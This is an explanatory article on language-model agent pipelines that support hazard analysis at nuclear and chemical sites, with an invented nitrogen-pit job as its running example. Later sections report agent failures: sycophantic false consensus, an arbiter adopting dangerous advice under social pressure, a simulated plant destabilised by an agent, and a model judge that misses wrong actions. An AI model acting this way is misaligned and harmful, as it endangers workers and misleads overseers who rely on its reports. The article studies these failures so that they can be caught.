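# Language-model agent pipelines for hazard analysis at high-hazard facilities: how they work, how often they err and how people review them

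## Hazard analysis at high-hazard sites and where language models enter it

Hazard analysis means finding what could cause harm in a job or an industrial process, judging how that harm could come about, and choosing measures against it. High-hazard facilities are sites where an accident could kill or cause wide harm, such as nuclear facilities, national laboratories and chemical plants. They analyze hazards before work starts and keep a written record of the result. By 2023 researchers had begun to test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could take over parts of this analysis. The obvious candidates are the tasks that require the most reading: searching old accident reports, identifying hazards in long documents, and comparing a work plan with the precautions it should contain. People still decide whether the work can go ahead.

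### How a job becomes safe to start

The US Department of Energy owns nuclear sites and national laboratories, and its contractors plan work there in a repeating cycle. The Department of Energy's *Integrated Safety Management Policy* (2011) gives the cycle five functions and treats authorisation as a separate principle. With authorisation put in its place, the order is:

1. Define the work: what the job is, which tasks it contains, who and what it needs.
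2. Find and analyse the hazards.
3. Choose the controls and put them in place.
4. Authorise the work, on conditions that everyone has agreed beforehand.
5. Do the work within the controls.
6. Feed back what the job taught, so that the next plan is better.

Berkeley Lab, one of the department's laboratories, splits the fourth step in two. It first authorises the work, then authorises each worker, who must have the right training. A work plan accompanies the job through the whole process and sets out its steps, hazards and controls.

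A hazard is a source of possible harm, and the Department of Energy's *Integration of Hazard Analyses* (2020) adds that likelihood has no part in the definition. A full gas cylinder is a hazard even if it has stood in its rack for ten years without hurting anyone. Risk combines how probable an event is with how bad its consequences would be. A control removes a hazard, makes harm less likely (a preventive control) or limits the harm once something has gone wrong (a mitigative control). Analysts at the department's sites first evaluate each accident scenario as though no controls existed. If they are assessing risk, they then repeat the evaluation with the controls in place. A model therefore makes a mistake if it drops overpressure from its list because the drawing shows a relief valve, which is there to protect against overpressure.

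Controls also have an order of preference, the hierarchy of controls. In NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, the version from the US research institute for occupational safety, it has five levels:

1. Elimination: remove the hazard, for example by changing a process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution: use something safer in its place.
3. Engineering controls: put a barrier, a ventilation system or a similar device between the hazard and the worker.
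4. Administrative controls: training, job rotation, limits on who may enter an area.
5. Personal protective equipment: gloves, hard hats, respirators.

The first three rank higher because they protect people while depending little on what those people do. A respirator works only if the worker wears it properly every time. The Department of Energy uses a slightly different list, which merges elimination with substitution and adds a level for keeping less of the dangerous material on hand. The department also treats reliance on protective equipment as a sign that further analysis might find a better control.

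### One job or a whole plant

A hazard analysis can cover a single job or an entire facility. For a job, the analyst goes through the tasks and identifies what could hurt the people doing them, usually producing a job hazards analysis. For a facility or a process within it, a team also considers what could harm other workers, the public and the environment. For the department's nuclear facilities, the result is the documented safety analysis, which is the basis for permission to operate.

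Information has to pass between the facility analysis and the job analysis. In the integration handbook's example, whoever plans valve maintenance needs the facility's figures for the amount, form and location of hazardous material. A job analysis may also find a chemical exposure that the facility analysis never covered. Hazards can be missed at the boundary between the two, because facility analysts usually screen out ordinary industrial hazards that general safety standards already cover. A small quantity of flammable liquid would normally be screened out, but it has to be included if a fire there could release radioactive material.

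The Department of Energy's *Chemical Process Hazards Analysis* (2004) describes two methods that are very common at the larger scale. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team divides a process into sections and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow or pressure. For each combination, such as "no flow", the team works out what could cause it, what would follow and which safeguards are in place. A HAZOP of a large process takes one to four weeks of team sessions, and the method typically doesn't cover occupational hazards such as hot surfaces and noise.

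Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the equipment. For each component, the team lists the ways it can fail, how each failure would affect the rest of the system and how people would notice it. Because the team considers failures one at a time, FMEA is an inefficient way to find accidents that happen only when two things fail at once.

Both methods depend on the people doing the analysis. Diemert and Weber (2023) point out in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* that the outcome varies with the analysts' experience, attentiveness, creativity and knowledge of the system. Checklists help up to a point, but according to the integration handbook, people who follow them blindly can miss hazards and stop thinking.

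### An invented job: the nitrogen pit

The following work plan is an invention and describes no real site. A plant pipes nitrogen gas through a concrete pit below ground, and a valve in the pit leaks. Two fitters are to replace it. The planner's draft reads:

1. Close the upstream valve and bleed the pressure from the line.
2. Test the air at the pit opening with a portable oxygen meter.
3. Climb down the ladder with tools and welding cable.
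4. Cut out the leaking valve.
5. Weld in the new valve.
6. Reopen the upstream valve and check the welds for leaks.

The job has six main hazards.

| Hazard | Where it comes from | Control in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen deficiency | Nitrogen from the leak collects in the pit and displaces the air | One air test at the opening before entry |
| Stored pressure | Gas remains in the line when the fitters cut it | Close the upstream valve, bleed the line |
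| Fire | Sparks and hot metal reach something combustible | Shields over combustibles, a fire watch |
| Fumes | Cutting and welding in a small space | Respirators |
| Electric shock | Welding equipment and cable on a damp floor | Cable inspection, dry insulating gloves |
| Falls | The ladder and the open edge of the pit | Barrier round the opening, ladder inspection |

The welding hazards are standard ones. *OSHA Welding, Cutting and Brazing 1910.252*, in the trade magazine ISHN, lists metal fumes, burns and electric shock among them. Shields and fire watches appear in the *Welding, Cutting and Brazing* rule from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

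Of these hazards, oxygen deficiency is the most likely to kill someone. Nitrogen makes up 78% of air and has no smell, and a person who walks into too much of it feels nothing wrong. They can lose consciousness after one or two breaths. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Hazards of Nitrogen Asphyxiation* (2003) reports 85 nitrogen asphyxiation incidents in American workplaces between 1992 and 2002, with 80 deaths. In 67 of the incidents, people were in or around a confined area and failed to detect the nitrogen. About a tenth of those who died had gone in to rescue someone else. OSHA classes air with less than 19.5% oxygen as oxygen-deficient; normal air has 20.9%.

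The draft lists a control for every hazard in the table, but relying on one air test at the opening is a serious weakness. That test gives little information about the air at the bottom of the pit and none about the air an hour later. The Chemical Safety Board recommends continuously monitoring the whole confined space and blowing in fresh air from before the job begins until it ends. Step 1 also doesn't specify where the bled gas goes. If it vents into the pit, the control for stored pressure makes the oxygen deficiency worse.

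One of the board's cases closely resembles this job. The day before a contractor was due to clean a coating tank, a crew tested it and then ventilated it with nitrogen, which they took for compressed air. Nobody tested the atmosphere again the next morning. The contractor climbed in and collapsed, two plant employees went in after him, and all three men died.

### Why planners seldom read the incident reports in full

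A planner who knew about the coating-tank case would probably write step 2 differently. Incident databases contain many similar cases, recorded through the feedback step of the planning cycle. The Department of Energy lists occurrence reports among the sources that analysts should review when evaluating hazards.

The volume of safety records makes hazard analysis difficult. In *HARNESS*, which describes a hazard-forecasting system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Das, Wiggins and colleagues (2025) assembled 65,107 documents from four collections covering 1990 to 2024. They include structured incident reports, lessons-learned narratives, injury and illness records, and site-specific reports. Each document has an event name, a date, a place, a summary and a full text. The full texts average 1,677 words, or about 109 million words in total. Someone reading 250 words a minute for forty hours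 a week would need three and a half years to read them all, and about six months to read the summaries alone. Half the full texts have 678 words or fewer, but the longest has more than 63,000, so a crucial sentence may be buried deep in a long document.

A planner with a job starting next week can therefore read only a few reports, and would traditionally find them by keyword search. A search for "valve" and "pit" would miss the coating tank report because it mentions neither word, even though what happened in the tank could also happen in the pit.

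### Language models, agents and retrieval

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. When given an incident report and asked for the hazards, it returns a list. It has no information about a particular site unless someone supplies the documents. Even then, it can write a fluent sentence that the documents don't support, which is called an unsupported claim or, more commonly, a hallucination.

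In an early test, Diemert and Weber gave ChatGPT only a short description of a water heater and asked it 78 questions, such as whether switching the heater on too early could overheat the water. They report that ChatGPT was then running GPT-3. Both authors marked every word of the answers as useful, correct but useless, or incorrect. Fifty answers (64%) contained something correct and useful, and 46 (59%) contained something incorrect. At least 18 answers must therefore have contained both, so a reader could not accept or reject them whole. Errors also increased with the system's complexity. About a tenth of the words were incorrect for the simplest heater and more than a third for the most elaborate. The model is long obsolete, and the percentages are not evidence of how current models perform.

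Most later systems give the model documents to work from and divide the task among agents. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools such as a search function. A pipeline is a sequence of agents and ordinary software that turns documents into a hazard report. For the nitrogen job, one agent might summarise the work plan, another search for similar incidents, a third extract hazards from the search results, and a fourth compare those hazards with the planned controls before a safety professional reads the result. HARNESS works broadly like this. Early mistakes affect later steps. If the summary leaves out the word "pit", the search may return ordinary welding accidents, and the later agents will then work from the wrong incidents.

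The search usually relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant passages and gives them to the model as the basis for its answer. Software splits the reports into passages and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then turns the planner's query into an embedding and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to it.

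A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for two lists *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the lists' vector lengths. The result is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the nitrogen plan were (3, 4), the coating-tank report (4, 3) and a report on a forklift collision (4, −3), the plan would score 24/25 = 0.96 against the tank report and 0 against the forklift report. The search would return the tank report even though it shares few words with the plan. Each site has to measure how well real embeddings match real incident reports.

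### Precision, recall and F1

To measure a pipeline, experts first agree on the right answers for a set of cases, the reference set. Precision is the share of the reported items that are correct. Recall is the share of the true items that the pipeline found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The six hazards of the nitrogen job can serve as the reference for comparing two hypothetical pipelines. Pipeline A reports fire, fumes, electric shock and falls, but misses oxygen deficiency and stored pressure. Pipeline B reports all six, but also reports radiation, a crane lift and a toxic chemical, none of which is near the pit.

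| | Reported | Correct | Missed hazards | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Pipeline B | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The two reports have the same F1 score. The safety professional spends a few minutes striking three lines from B's report. Every line in A's report is true, but it omits the nitrogen. If the safety professional doesn't think of it unprompted, two fitters climb into the pit relying on a single air test.

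False alarms also cause problems, especially in large numbers. Three are a nuisance, but sixty would make the six real hazards hard to find and lead reviewers to skim. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which is hard to defend in hazard analysis, so an evaluation should report recall separately. Recall, in turn, gives every hazard equal weight. If Pipeline A had missed falls and fumes instead, all its scores would have been the same, so an evaluation should also name the hazards that the pipeline missed.

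## Dividing the work among agents

HARNESS, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's hazard-forecasting system, splits a hazard analysis among eight agents. It is intended for work planners and safety professionals at the Department of Energy's laboratories, who submit a work plan and receive a report of similar past events, hazards and controls missing from the plan, and the policies that apply. Das and colleagues, who described the system in November 2025, built it on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and also used Perplexity, a service that searches the web and summarises what it finds. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o. The same division of labour could run on any of them, but it is worth using only if a team of agents finds more hazards than one good prompt.

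### From work plan to report

Once ordinary software has prepared the incident documents for searching, the agents divide the work as follows.

| Agent | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request and the other agents' results | Coordination of the whole run |
| Summarisation | The submitted documents | A structured summary: scope, parts of the work, operating context |
| Retrieval | A query drawn from the plan | A ranked list of similar past events |
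| Failure-mode analysis | The summary and the past events | A list of critical failures, their effects and recommended measures |
| Hazard-control extraction | Text that describes hazards and controls | Pairs of one hazard and one control, stored in a database |
| Control analysis | The stored pairs | An assessment of which hazards have controls |
| Policy matching | Critical failures and recommended measures | A link from each recommendation to a laboratory policy or outside rule |
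| Report | All the results above | The final vulnerability report |

Das and colleagues don't describe every hand-over, so the table's inputs for failure-mode analysis and extraction are inferred from the order of the stages. The paper also gives little detail on how the orchestrator decides what to run and when.

Suppose a planner submits the draft for the nitrogen pit. In a good run, the summarisation agent records that the job is to replace a valve on a nitrogen line in a below-ground pit, with cutting and welding. The retrieval agent finds the coating-tank deaths. The analysis can then take two routes. In one, the failure-mode agent starts from the equipment and works through failures, causes and effects. For example, the closed upstream valve might leak past a worn seat, and nitrogen would then keep entering the pit while the fitters are inside. The agent might recommend disconnecting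 the line instead of relying on one valve.

The extraction agent could first take "oxygen deficiency, continuous monitoring" from the text of an incident report and "oxygen deficiency, one air test at the opening" from the text of the plan. The control-analysis agent would then compare the two and report a weak control. The policy agent would link the recommendation to the laboratory's confined-space rules, and the report agent would put everything into one document.

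A hazard can reach the report by either of two routes. If the search misses the coating tank, the failure-mode agent may still find the nitrogen hazard by considering the leaking valve. But both routes start from the same summary, so one omission there can make both miss the hazard.

Das and colleagues argue that their design separates retrieval, reasoning, validation and human feedback, yet none of the eight agents compares the summary with the original plan. The report agent checks compliance, but on the finished document. The Hazard Identification Tool from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, first expands a short account of a system into a fuller description and a set of requirements. A person reviews these before the tool proposes hazards. For the nitrogen job, a planner who knows the pit could probably check a ten-line summary in a minute, before any other agent uses it.

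### Citations, confidence and feedback in REFSafE

*REFSafE* (Das, Elgedawy and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to HARNESS, from the same team with one new member. The system draws on similar material but must tie every risk assessment to evidence it has retrieved. Each statement cites its source, which may be a document, a link or a past event. A safety professional who doubts a statement about nitrogen, for example, can open the incident report behind it.

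A citation makes a statement easier to check but doesn't guarantee that it is true. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) tested systems that answer scientific questions from retrieved documents. Their diagnostics, which used a model as judge, indicated that leading models could find the relevant documents but fail to use their content in the answer. A hazard report with this fault would look well sourced, and a busy reader might not open the sources to discover the problem. In *From Data to Evidence*, Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara of Idaho National Laboratory propose a stricter arrangement for drafting reactor safety reports, in which the chain of evidence is the authority rather than the language model.

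Even perfect citations cover only what the report contains. A missed hazard has no sentence, so it has no citation to check.

REFSafE's confidence signals have a similar limit. The system derives them from how relevant the retrieved passages are and how well the sources agree, so they can't reflect a report that the search missed. If the search for the nitrogen job returned twelve reports of welding fires, all relevant to welding and all agreeing that sparks are dangerous, both signals could be high even though REFSafE's report omitted the hazard most likely to kill the fitters.

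HARNESS already let safety professionals refine its predictions. In REFSafE, they validate predictions and give structured feedback, which the system uses in what Das and colleagues call a continuous calibration loop. If reviewers are asked only whether each line is correct, the system will receive many corrections to wrong lines but almost no information about missed hazards, so reviewers also need to be asked what is missing. The REFSafE abstract reports improved reliability in a preliminary deployment but gives no figure.

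### The case for several agents

The engineering argument for splitting the work is mainly that each agent can focus on one part of it. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026), which describes a six-agent system for automated planning, argues that each agent can have a focused prompt, its own tools and only the information it needs, instead of handling the whole problem in every call. For example, an agent that extracts hazard-control pairs doesn't need the laboratory's entire policy manual in its prompt.

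In *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, Hildebrandt (2026) makes a related argument about nuclear plant operations. He argues that the practical reason to use several agents is to watch several narrow things at once, not to imitate a committee. One agent can follow the alarms while another follows the procedure.

Separate stages also leave intermediate results that people can inspect, whereas a single prompt returns only its answer. If a HARNESS report omits continuous monitoring, someone can check the hazard-control database to see whether the extraction agent missed the control or the matching agent lost it. A pipeline can also pass tasks that need exact answers to ordinary software. In the six-agent planning system, for example, the planning agent calls a solver to work out the plan.

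These are good reasons for dividing the work, but they are design arguments. Das and colleagues assert in the HARNESS paper that single prompts handle traceability, changing regulations and site-specific details poorly. As support, they cite a survey of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. In their own evaluation, they compared embeddings and search methods and graded finished reports, but they never gave the same work plans to one well-written prompt.

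Splitting the work also creates problems that don't arise with a single prompt. Hildebrandt describes agents that work from different pictures of the same plant. In one discussion they assume that a pump is available, while in another they have established that it isn't. Each discussion makes sense on its own, and a summary can combine them as if they were compatible. This could happen with the nitrogen draft because it doesn't specify where the bled gas goes. A failure-mode agent could assume that the gas vents outdoors while a control-analysis agent assumes nothing about it, and the final report might then approve the bleed step without anyone having asked where the gas goes.

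Designers must also choose whether agents or code decide the order of work. In a fully autonomous system, agents choose which other agents to call and when. In a fixed workflow, ordinary code makes those choices. The planning system combines the two approaches. A router agent sorts each request into one of three types and then sends it down a set path. One advantage of a set path for hazard analysis is that no run can finish without the control check.

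### One prompt against a dialogue: HAZDIAL

A more direct test came from Oak Ridge in June 2026. In *Enhancing Operational Safety via Agentic Dialogue Hazard Identification Analysis*, Das, Elgedawy and colleagues (2026) argue that a model answering in one pass is brittle because it doesn't correct itself, deliberate or refine its answer as safety engineers do. In their framework, HAZDIAL, agents discuss the same question with one another, whereas the agents in HARNESS do different jobs.

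The team took 213 work orders with their hazards from an internal dataset and prepared a description of each job's scope and a master list of hazards. The task was to identify, from that closed list, the hazards that belonged to each job. They compared four set-ups:

- Single prompt: the model answers once.
- Debate: agents challenge each other's answers.
- Discussion: agents build on each other's answers.
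- Evolved debate: an evolutionary algorithm chooses how the debate runs.

Debate and discussion differ largely in the instructions agents receive. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), a separate study, gives typical wording for both. Under the cooperative instruction, an agent should look for common ground and concede readily when another agent has a point. Under the adversarial instruction, which includes the warning that "premature consensus is a failure", an agent should stress-test every position, including its own. In a hazard debate, one agent might propose "oxygen deficiency" and another might ask which step of the plan could cause it.

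An evolutionary algorithm tries many combinations of settings, scores the results, keeps the best combinations, varies them and repeats. In HAZDIAL, it selected three rounds with a thorough proposer, a strict critic, medium reasoning depth and a high cap on the number of proposals. This combination makes intuitive sense because a proposer with a high cap can propose many items, which helps recall, and a strict critic removes the doubtful ones, which helps precision.

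Das and colleagues ran the comparison on two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-OSS 20B, a small model whose weights are public, and the larger GPT-4.1. Debate had a higher F1 than the single prompt on both models, and the gain was statistically significant on GPT-OSS. On GPT-4.1, discussion had the highest recall, and the evolved debate had higher F1 and accuracy than the ordinary debate.

HAZDIAL supports the claim that several agents can beat one prompt, at least on this task, but the poster gives only the direction of its results, not their size. A planner would need the size to decide whether debate is worth the extra model calls. Three rounds between a proposer and a critic take about six calls, while the single prompt takes one. A fair comparison would give the alternative to debate six calls as well, for instance to answer the question six times and combine the answers (self-consistency)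 or to criticise and revise its own draft (self-critique). The poster mentions both methods in connection with its significance testing but doesn't list how they scored against debate.

The evolved policy also needs to be tested on work orders that the algorithm didn't use to choose its settings, because settings chosen by their score on one set of orders will fit that set to some degree. The poster doesn't mention keeping separate orders for this test.

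The recall result is probably the most interesting one for a hazard analyst. If discussion finds the most real hazards and debate has the better F1, site operators who worry more about missed hazards than false alarms might prefer discussion. The poster doesn't explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that cooperative agents tend to keep each other's suggestions, while adversarial agents tend to remove them.

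Results elsewhere suggest this pattern won't hold for every task. *DialogGuard* (2025) compared four ways of spotting psychological harm in chatbot replies: a single agent, a pair in which the second agent corrects the first, a debate and a majority vote. The debate had higher recall but flagged too many borderline cases, while the correcting pair and the vote gave the best balance.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared a single agent with a two-round panel on six datasets and found that whether the panel did better or worse depended on the task. The panel scored 8.5 points higher on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, but 4.4 points lower on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. On three of the six datasets, the difference could have been due to chance. The comparison favoured the panel, which ran on GPT-5.5 Chat while the single agent ran on the smaller GPT-5 mini, so the panel's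 lower score on SciFact is striking.

### What a closed list cannot test

A closed list makes scoring simple, because nobody has to judge whether "bad air in the pit" means the same thing as "oxygen deficiency". But HAZDIAL therefore tests recognition, which is easier than thinking of a hazard unprompted because the list already names the answer.

The list also can't contain a hazard that nobody thought of when compiling it, so a model restricted to the list can't report that hazard. If the people who wrote the original work orders all overlooked it, the reference set probably lacks it too. In that case, an unrestricted model that correctly reported the hazard would be marked wrong, which would lower its measured precision.

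A correct label can also come from a wrong analysis. Suppose a model labels the nitrogen job "oxygen deficiency" because pits often have poor air. It gets full marks even though its analysis missed the leaking nitrogen valve, which makes this pit far more dangerous than most. The label also doesn't show why one air test isn't enough.

In a test of open-ended analysis, the model would write its own list of hazards, with the source of each and the step at which it arises, and experts would match the list against the reference set. This would take more work per job, but it would show whether debate helps agents think of hazards or only choose among them.

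### Different failures behind a better average

*Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, compares a single agent with a hierarchy of a leader, a planner and an executor. Although the task is following a procedure rather than finding hazards, the test shows more clearly what changes when several agents replace one. The agents had to shut down and restart a nuclear reactor under a standard scenario from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The procedure has 26 steps and 66 separate control actions. Each version ran 100 times, on models that the abstract doesn't name.

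Completion rose from 66.12% with one agent to 78.46% with the hierarchy. These can't be percentages of runs completed, because 100 runs would give whole numbers. They would fit a count of steps completed, with 1,719 and 2,040 out of 2,600. If so, the single agent left almost nine of the 26 steps undone in an average run, and the hierarchy left between five and six. This is a real improvement, but neither completion rate is close to what a reactor operator would accept.

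The study then traced how runs went wrong and defined three types of failure: context overwriting, verification omission and rejection deadlock. The names suggest that an agent may lose earlier information when new text displaces it, skip a check, or get stuck because proposals keep being rejected. A separate measure, retrieval redundancy, tracks wasted searches. Each mechanism in the hierarchy reduced particular failures but introduced others that the single agent never had. Rejection deadlock, for example, presumably requires one agent that proposes and another that can refuse.

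A site that moves its hazard pipeline from one prompt to several agents therefore has to look for new kinds of error as well as count the old ones. The new pipeline may score better on average because it omits fewer details of the work plan, even if it sometimes drops a hazard when its agents debate. Reviewers used to checking for omitted details could miss those dropped hazards.

*OperAItor* (2026) tested agents in a simulated chemical plant, where averages hid a similar problem. An agent could usually recover from a single pump trip by starting the spare pump. But in one scenario with a leaking drum, an agent running on GPT-5 nano without a validator lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drew liquid out even faster. The plant tripped after about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 minutes without an agent.

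*OperAItor* also tried a second language model as judge of the agent's actions. In a scenario with a failing hydrogen pressure valve, the agent destabilised the plant by repeatedly cutting throughput and changing the pressure setpoint, both with and without the judge. Adding a judge therefore doesn't guarantee that wrong actions are caught, especially if the judge also rates them as reasonable.

### Shared blind spots

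Two people who check each other's work help most when they make different mistakes, but agents built on the same model share the same training, whatever roles their prompts assign. If that training left the model poor at recognizing that a leaking nitrogen valve can displace the oxygen in a pit, the proposer may not raise the hazard and the critic may not notice the omission.

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure disables several components through something they share. Two backup pumps, for example, give little extra protection if both depend on one power cable. The *Nuclear AI Wiki*, an online reference on AI in nuclear operations, applies the idea to agents and calls the result "monoculture collapse". In a list of fallback modes, *Nuclear AI Wiki's Degradation and Recovery* places several agents on one base model, whose independence is compromised, just above a single agent.

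A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that one agent misses the nitrogen hazard on 20% of jobs like this one. If three agents missed it independently, all three would miss it on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of jobs. Now suppose instead that half of each agent's misses have a shared cause. Let *c* be the chance that the shared cause strikes and makes every agent miss the hazard, and let *r* be the chance that an agent misses it for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent. For *n* agents,

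P(all miss) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *rⁿ*.

With *c* = 0.10 and *r* = 0.11, one agent still misses the hazard on 20% of jobs. Three agents together miss it on about 10%, more than twelve times the rate expected if their errors were independent. A hundred agents would also miss it on about 10%, because extra agents shrink only the second term. These numbers are invented, but whenever agents share a cause of error, adding more agents cannot bring the miss rate below *c*.

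Agents that run on different models can still go wrong together if they read the same faulty summary or search results. A site that wants independent opinions therefore has to vary the evidence as well as the model, for example by having one agent read the original work plan while another reads the summary. Using models from different developers should also lower *c*, though probably not to zero, because developers train on much of the same public text.

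HARNESS uses GPT-4o to summarise the plan, interpret the query and write from the retrieved passages. Das and colleagues report each HAZDIAL comparison by model, which suggests that the proposer and critic ran on the same model. If so, debate helped by making the model go over the question again rather than by combining different knowledge. A second look is useful for catching slips, but it helps much less with a hazard that the model doesn't recognise at all.

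### When the majority is wrong

Even when one agent finds the hazard, the others can remove it. The chance of this depends on how the pipeline combines their answers. The next table compares two rules for three independent agents: keep an item if any agent reports it, or keep it only if at least two do.

| Item | One agent reports it | Any of three | At least two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary hazard | 90% | 99.9% | 97% |
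| An unusual hazard | 40% | 78% | 35% |
| A false alarm | 10% | 27% | 3% |

Voting works well in the first and last rows, where it keeps nearly all the ordinary hazards and removes most false alarms. But for the unusual hazard, a vote among three agents does worse than one agent alone. This happens with any hazard that an agent finds less than half the time, because the agents that miss it usually outnumber those that find it. These are the hazards a site would want help with, since its planners can generally list the ordinary ones themselves.

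Debate at least exposes agents to the minority's reasons, which should help. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*. They wrote 100 cases in which some web passages give safe guidance and others give dangerous guidance. Five agents debated each case, and another model, the arbiter, read the transcript and decided. The researchers kept the question and evidence the same and changed only the social setting. In one version, three agents argued for the dangerous advice and two for the safe advice. In others, the agent with the dangerous advice had an impressive job title, or the agents on that side argued very confidently.

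Models working alone reliably rejected the dangerous advice. After debates under social pressure, the arbiter adopted it in up to 100% of cases, even though the safe evidence was still available. The tests used four models, including GPT-4o, which HARNESS runs on.

The cases came from the web, not from industrial sites, and the researchers decided in advance which agents would argue for what. The 100% is therefore a worst case. It measures how an arbiter responds to a wrong majority, not how often one forms. In a hazard pipeline, a wrong majority could form without anyone arranging it. If three agents have read only about welding fires and a fourth has read about the coating tank, the three will sincerely argue that fire is the main danger.

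Agents can also drift into agreement even when no answer has a majority at the start. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of the field, warns of sycophancy, where agents agree in order to please each other. Hildebrandt describes agents that adopt each other's framing before the evidence justifies it, and coordinators that play down minority objections in the summary. He adds that if an agent times out, the others may take its silence for agreement. All of these would make a transcript show less disagreement, so agreement can't serve as evidence that the answer is right. It isn't a bad sign in itself either, since HAZDIAL's evolved debate was more inclined to agreement than the ordinary one and also scored better.

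Mao and colleagues found that changing the procedure removed most of the problem. The arbiter first reads the evidence alone and commits to an answer. Software then strips names, titles and claims of certainty from the debate transcript. The arbiter may change its answer only if the debate contains evidence it had not considered. With these changes, the arbiter adopted dangerous advice in at most 2% of cases with each of the four models.

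A hazard pipeline could use the procedure with one adjustment, because its worst error is to omit a hazard. Each agent would record its hazards, with sources, before reading the other agents' lists. Every listed hazard would then stay in the report unless another agent produced evidence against it, and a vote would not count as evidence. The pipeline could also use Hildebrandt's remedies for false consensus, which are a table that sets each claim beside its evidence and a field for what remains uncertain. The report would be longer and contain more false alarms. On the nitrogen job, the extra line might read "oxygen deficiency: raised by one agent of four, see coating-tank deaths", which the safety professional could read in a few seconds.

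## Finding past incidents that bear on a planned job

In HARNESS, the retrieval agent searches the collection of 65,107 documents for old accident reports that could help protect the crew on a planned job. Das and colleagues gave the formulas for the search and tested it on five work plans. In the best version, nearly all of the top five results were relevant, but it is not known how many relevant reports the search missed.

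### How HARNESS searches

HARNESS first cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into an embedding. The chunk size appears to be 1,024 tokens (the word pieces that language models read), or roughly 770 English words. At that size, more than half of the full texts fit in one chunk, and the longest needs over eighty. A search then takes six steps.

1. **Split.** GPT-4o interprets the work plan. If the plan covers several things or is vague, it splits the query *Q* into subqueries *Q₁*, *Q₂* and so on.
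2. **Paraphrase.** The system rewrites each subquery in several ways and keeps a paraphrase *q* only if cos(*q*, *Qᵢ*) ≥ 0.8.
3. **Search.** For each paraphrase, it takes the *K* chunks *c* with the highest cos(*q*, *c*).
4. **Merge and cut.** It merges these lists and keeps a chunk only if its best cosine similarity with any of the queries is at least 0.5.
5. **Rerank.** A cross-encoder gives each remaining chunk a score, *s* = *f*(*Q*, *c*), and the system sorts the chunks by it.
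6. **Answer.** The top *k* chunks go into GPT-4o's prompt, and GPT-4o writes its answer from them.

Because an embedding model processes the plan and the report separately, HARNESS can embed the whole collection in advance. A cross-encoder processes the two together, so it can detect connections that separate embeddings lose. It is far slower, so it scores only the chunks that remain after step 4 and can't recover a report that the search has already missed.

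Paraphrases can find useful reports that the original subquery would miss. For example, if a subquery has the embedding (1, 0) and a useful report has (0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0, so the subquery alone would never find the report. A paraphrase at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8 to the subquery, just enough to keep it, and 0.6 to the report, which is above the cutoff of 0.5, so the paraphrase finds the report.

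For the nitrogen pit, the subqueries might be "cutting and welding in a small space", "nitrogen leak in a below-ground pit" and "air test before entry". Now suppose that someone filed the coating-tank deaths on the day, before anyone had worked out which gas was in the hose:

> Contractor entered coating tank to begin cleaning and collapsed. Crew had ventilated the tank the previous day with compressed air.

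This wording is invented, but first reports often omit the cause. The example contains none of the words "nitrogen", "pit", "valve" or "weld". A paraphrase of the third subquery, such as "worker collapses in an enclosed space that nobody retested", is much closer to it and could retrieve it.

The tank report might not stay near the top, because the cross-encoder in step 5 compares each chunk with the query, not with the paraphrase that retrieved it. If most of the query is about replacing a valve, reports on valve replacements will probably outrank the tank report.

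Das and colleagues don't report any test of the 0.8 and 0.5 thresholds. Cosine similarities from different embedding models aren't on a common scale, so a site that changes its model would have to set both again.

### Choosing an embedding model

The team chose the embedding model with a question-answering test. They picked 15 documents at random from ORPS, the Department of Energy's occurrence reporting system, and produced 100 questions with reference answers, partly by hand and partly with AI. They then measured how well the system's answers agreed with the reference answers when it searched with each embedding model.

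Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored highest with 75.3%, ahead of INF-Retriever-v1 (68.1%), SFR-Embedding-Mistral (67.1%) and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large (60.1%). Average times ranged from 1.9 to 2.7 seconds a question, a difference too small to matter to a planner. The description of the set-up names only three models and omits Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which may have been added late. With 100 questions, a score of 75.3% can't be a count of right answers, so it is presumably an average of partial marks.

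The bigger problem is that these questions differ from those a planner would ask. Each was written from a document that contains the answer and probably shares some of the question's vocabulary, whereas a planner starts from a job and doesn't know whether a useful report exists. It is also unclear from the paper whether the system had to find the 15 documents among the other 65,000 or searched only those 15, which would be much easier. A site choosing an embedding model would learn more by testing candidates on a handful of its own work plans.

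### Five work plans, six ways to search

Das and colleagues compared six retrieval variants on five work plans and took the top ten documents from each variant. They scored up to 25 different documents per plan by hand, from 0 to 2.

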